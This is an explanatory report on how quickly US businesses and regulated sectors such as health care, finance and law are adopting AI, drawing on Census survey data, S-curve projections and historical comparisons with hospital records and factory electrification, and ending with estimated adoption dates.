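The longest official series on business use of AI comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Until late 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. That is a doubling about every 18 months, and its match with House's figure for chip performance is a coincidence. In November 2025 the bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%, so the figures before and after the change aren't comparable.

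According to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the survey goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a panel of 1.2 million, and each business answers once every 12 weeks. The table averages the two-weekly figures over four 12-week rounds, each covering the whole panel once. The figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, compiled by a health-care AI consultant.

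| 12 weeks ending | All US employers | Health care and social assistance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | 20.7% |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 20.9% |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 22.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 25.0% |

Among all employers, the odds of using AI rose from 0.217 in the first round to 0.303 in the last, a factor of 1.40 in 36 weeks, or 1.62 a year. The odds are 1 when half of employers use AI, so they still have to grow 3.3-fold. At the current rate, that takes about two and a half years from the middle of the last round, and half of US employers will use AI by February 2029. The same calculation with the data available in the summer, a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months, gave late 2029.

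The date is fragile, as a few small changes to the calculation show.

| Change | Half of US employers by |
|---|---|
| None | February 2029 |
| Last round one point higher | September 2028 |
| Last round one point lower | October 2029 |
| Pace of the last two rounds only | July 2028 |
| Pace of the first two rounds only | August 2030 |
| Constant doubling time instead of an S-curve | August 2028 |
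| Straight line instead of an S-curve | January 2030 |
| S-curve that levels off at 60% of employers | March 2030 |

The constant doubling time in the table is just under 22 months, so adoption by firms is one AI trend currently growing at about the pace of Moore's Law. The causes have nothing to do with transistors, and the pace can't last because the share of firms can't exceed 100%.

Short-term trends in this series have misled people before. In the autumn of 2025, adoption at firms with over 250 employees seemed to be falling, and Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* described demand as surprisingly flimsy. Willison's averages show that, on the new question, adoption in that size group rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

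The newest data points are also hard to interpret. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Census Bureau changed its question to match from 19 October. The share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in one survey, as IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports, while the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has established that the new name caused this, but it would be unwise to fit a curve across the change.

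Firms' own plans are a partial guide to AI adoption. In *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the AI use that industries expected with what they reported six months later. The average miss was within two percentage points. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then faster, and lately about as expected. In the latest case, TechInformed reports that over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Predicting adoption in 2029 is much harder than predicting it six months ahead.

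The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecasts slower adoption. According to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), it estimates that 20.3% of firms used AI in 2025 and projects that about 45% will by the end of the decade, with over 80% use among firms with at least 250 employees. The odds that a firm uses AI would then grow by a factor of only 1.26 a year, and half of all firms would use it around 2031. The OECD assumes no extra government support, and its average includes countries well behind the United States.

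### Finance, health care and law

AI use in health care is above the national average but has been growing more slowly. In the table, the odds that a health care employer uses AI grow 1.43-fold a year. At that rate, half of the sector's employers would use AI by about the end of September 2029. The sector includes child care and nursing homes, and nursing homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices, according to Kent Applied.

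Finance is further along. FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve Board Tracks U.S. AI Adoption Rates* reports that roughly 30% of financial firms used AI around the end of 2025. By the summer of 2026 the Census figure for finance and insurance was 36.0%, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads. At the national pace of growth, half the sector's firms would use AI in the autumn of 2027. The sector's own pace is too unsteady to use for a projection. Adoption in finance grew 127% in the year to September 2025 on the older survey question, but the Census Bureau found no significant change between December and May on the new one. Law firms are counted in professional, scientific and technical services, where adoption is 37.6% and would pass half at about the same time as in finance. That group also includes engineers and software consultants, so the figure is probably too high for law.

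These figures cover all AI, not just conversational AI. They probably also leave out some conversational AI use, because an owner may not know that an employee asks ChatGPT about a contract.

Other surveys already put AI adoption above half. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares McKinsey's survey with an index from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents say their organisation regularly uses AI, and 55.9% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in September. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI.

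The Census figure is lower largely because most American employers are very small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion (2026)*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. At the national pace, by mid-2027 half of American employees would work for a firm that uses AI, about a year and a half before half of firms use it.

The surveys differ on whether health care leads or lags in AI use. It is above average in the Census data, but FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) ranks it behind finance, manufacturing and retail on Ramp's index. Ramp counts payments to AI companies and leaves out AI features inside other software. Clinics often get their note-taking tools as part of a records system, which may explain the difference.

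### Hospital records and factory motors

Electronic patient records show how quickly a regulated industry can adopt a technology when it has strong financial incentives. By the US government's count, 9.4% of general hospitals had at least a basic electronic records system in 2008, and 15.6% in 2010. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, the government paid hospitals and doctors tens of billions of dollars to use such systems, starting in 2011, and from 2015 cut Medicare payments to those that still didn't. The share of hospitals with a system reached 44.4% in 2012, 59.4% in 2013 and 75.5% in 2014.

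An S-curve through the 2008 and 2010 figures would have put the halfway point in about 2016, three or four years later than it came. The subsidies seem to be the main reason. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains In Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compared hospitals eligible for the subsidies with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric hospitals. The annual increase in adoption went from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals, and from 0.1 to 3.3 among ineligible ones. The software had not improved enough to explain the change, but eligible hospitals now had help paying for it and faced a penalty for waiting.

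Factories took far longer to electrify, although no regulator delayed them. The economist Paul David described the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned one long shaft that drove every machine by belts, so owners stacked the machines close to it on several floors. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could build on one floor and arrange machines in the order of the work. Productivity surged in the 1920s, about four decades after the technology appeared, according to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026),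 which applies this history to AI.

| Technology | Growth in the odds per year | Time from 10% to 50% at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories, 1899 to about 1920 | 1.16 times | 15 years |
| Hospital records before the subsidies, 2008 to 2010 | 1.33 times | 7.6 years |
| Hospital records with subsidies, 2010 to 2014 | 2.0 times | 3.1 years |
| AI in US health care, 2026 | 1.43 times | 6.2 years |
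| AI in all US firms, 2026 | 1.62 times | 4.5 years |

AI is spreading faster than unsubsidised hospital records and more slowly than subsidised ones. The comparison somewhat favours AI, because a firm counts as a user if anybody there used a chatbot for any business purpose in the past two weeks, while a hospital counted only if it had installed a whole system in at least one unit. A clinic that pastes AI summaries into an otherwise unchanged routine would count as an adopter in any survey, but it is like a factory that installed one big electric motor and kept its old layout, when the gains came from reorganising the work.

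### The slow view and the fast view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of products and the adoption of those products, and argue that adoption happens only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. They expect it to be slowest where errors are dangerous. One example is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. They expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades.

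The fast view starts from individuals. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in 2024 that about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached about 20% after two years and the personal computer about 20% after three. Uptake has continued since. In the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), the share of workers using it on the job rose from 33% to 41% between August 2024 and November 2025, and use outside work from 36% to 50%. A separate Census survey found about 55% of workers using AI on the job by August 2026, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*

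Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a computer cost thousands of dollars while a chatbot is free, and that most people used chatbots little. By their reading of the 2024 data, generative AI assisted 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Later figures support them. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and that nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their firm over three years. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts daily users at about 13% of working-age adults.

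Some forecasters accept all this and still expect rapid change, because they think AI itself will do the work of adoption. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that today's chatbots need a lot of tedious integration, but that an agent able to use a computer like a remote employee could join a company much as a new hire does. Firms might then skip the slow integration stage. The dispute is about whether an agent can get past the steps that belong to people, such as approving a budget or accepting responsibility for a mistake.

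If AI were making its own adoption easier, adoption should speed up by more than an S-curve predicts. It does so slightly in the Census data. The share rose by 1.0, 1.9 and 2.5 percentage points between successive rounds, whereas a steady S-curve would have given about 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9. But three increases are too few to settle the question, better marketing would produce the same pattern, and the change of wording then interrupts the series.

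Adoption of AI in regulated industries has followed the fast view where a professional stays in charge and the slow view where nobody does. Doctors' use of AI rose from 48% to 72% in little more than a year, which is hard to reconcile with a process that takes decades. But 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, even though they can afford any model they like.

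### What better and cheaper models change

Price is hardly an obstacle now for staff who want a chatbot. The average price of a million tokens fell 21% in October 2026, and the share of firms paying for AI rose by one percentage point, according to Inc. Russia's account of Ramp's data. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI that month. Falling prices matter more for customer service, where a bank may pay for millions of conversations. Support departments' share of the AI spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and they often used cheaper models. A few large buyers could have caused this increase, since about 1% of firms in the sample account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from it.

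Better models also make fewer mistakes, and agents that write software can do some of the work of connecting a chatbot to old systems. But even rich firms still complain about integration. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their local affiliates in the summer of 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, 30% used AI agents, 25% were testing them, and 90% had connected AI tools to internal systems. The firms cited integration, getting pilots into regular use, uncertain costs and benefits, limited data and a shortage of skills as difficulties. Better models help with some of these, but they don't remove a bank's uncertainty about whether a project is worth the money.

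Small practices have fewer resources for adopting AI. A law firm with three partners, for example, is unlikely to have anyone whose job is to review an AI vendor's contract. According to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026), the OECD lists finance, specialised skills and uncertainty about legal and data protection requirements among the barriers for smaller firms.

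British regulators said jointly in October that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the duties of the organisation that deploys it, Legal 500 reports. Some risks might grow as models improve. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which trading programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by reacting to each other's moves. If many firms use the same few models, their programs may also buy and sell at the same moment. In the British survey, three providers accounted for 79% of firms' cloud and computing relationships, and Lewis Silkin notes that only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a provider.

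Adoption also depends on whether customers want an assistant. Across the OECD, 68% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI in 2025, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74, and 43% of older adults saw no need for it. Older people make up a large share of hospital patients.

Hong Kong's regulator says controls should match an application's powers and possible effects, and does not ask for a person to approve every action. In Britain, Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, told Parliament that tools giving only general information fall outside financial regulation, and that this boundary may eventually have to shift. Tighter rules for general chatbots would remove one of their advantages over a bank's own assistant.

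### Estimated dates for each kind of use

No published source gives the dates below. They are original estimates, and each range is meant to contain the true date about two times in three. "Large" means at least 250 employees. The estimates assume that models keep improving at least as fast as doubling every two years, that no government pays for adoption as the US did for electronic hospital records, and that no accident leads to a ban.

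| Kind of use | Half of large organisations | Half of all organisations |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot used by staff | 2026–2027 | 2027–2030 |
| Drafting tool | 2027–2028 | 2028–2031 |
| Customer-facing assistant that writes its own answers | 2028–2031 | 2030–2036 |
| Deciding system in matters that affect a client | 2032–2040 | 2035 or later, possibly never |

The dates for staff chatbots come almost directly from the Census curve. Large firms of all kinds were at 41% in October and would pass 50% in the spring of 2027 at their recent pace. Large banks and hospitals may have passed 50% already. Finance and law are at the early end of the range for all organisations, and health care is towards the late end.

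In the AMA's surveys, the share of doctors using AI to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes rose from 20% to 30% between late 2024 and early 2026. If adoption follows an S-curve, that share would reach half around the start of 2028. The share using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes rose from 21% to 28% and would reach half a year later. These are shares of doctors, and a large hospital counts as a user long before half of its doctors use these tools.

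Simple customer assistants with prepared answers are already common in large banks, so the third row covers only assistants that compose replies on the regulated subject itself. In the British survey, 16% of firms had agents that communicate with customers, and another 34% planned or expected to. If all of them did so within a year, half of firms would have such agents by the middle of 2028. If adoption followed the pace of AI in US health care, it would reach half in 2031. Medicine and law will probably come later than finance, because a medical assistant for patients usually needs approval as a device and most US states restrict legal advice from anyone without a licence. Booking assistants for clinics could be common much sooner.

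The last row starts from the 2% of British firms whose agents have broad autonomy. To reach 50%, the odds have to grow 49-fold. That would take until 2032 at the pace of subsidised hospital records, late 2034 at the 2026 pace of all US firms, 2037 at the pace of US health care, and the 2050s at the pace of factory motors. Limited decisions such as prescription renewals may spread earlier if trials like Utah's go well. The law may always require a person in some matters, and there the share would stay near zero however good the models become.
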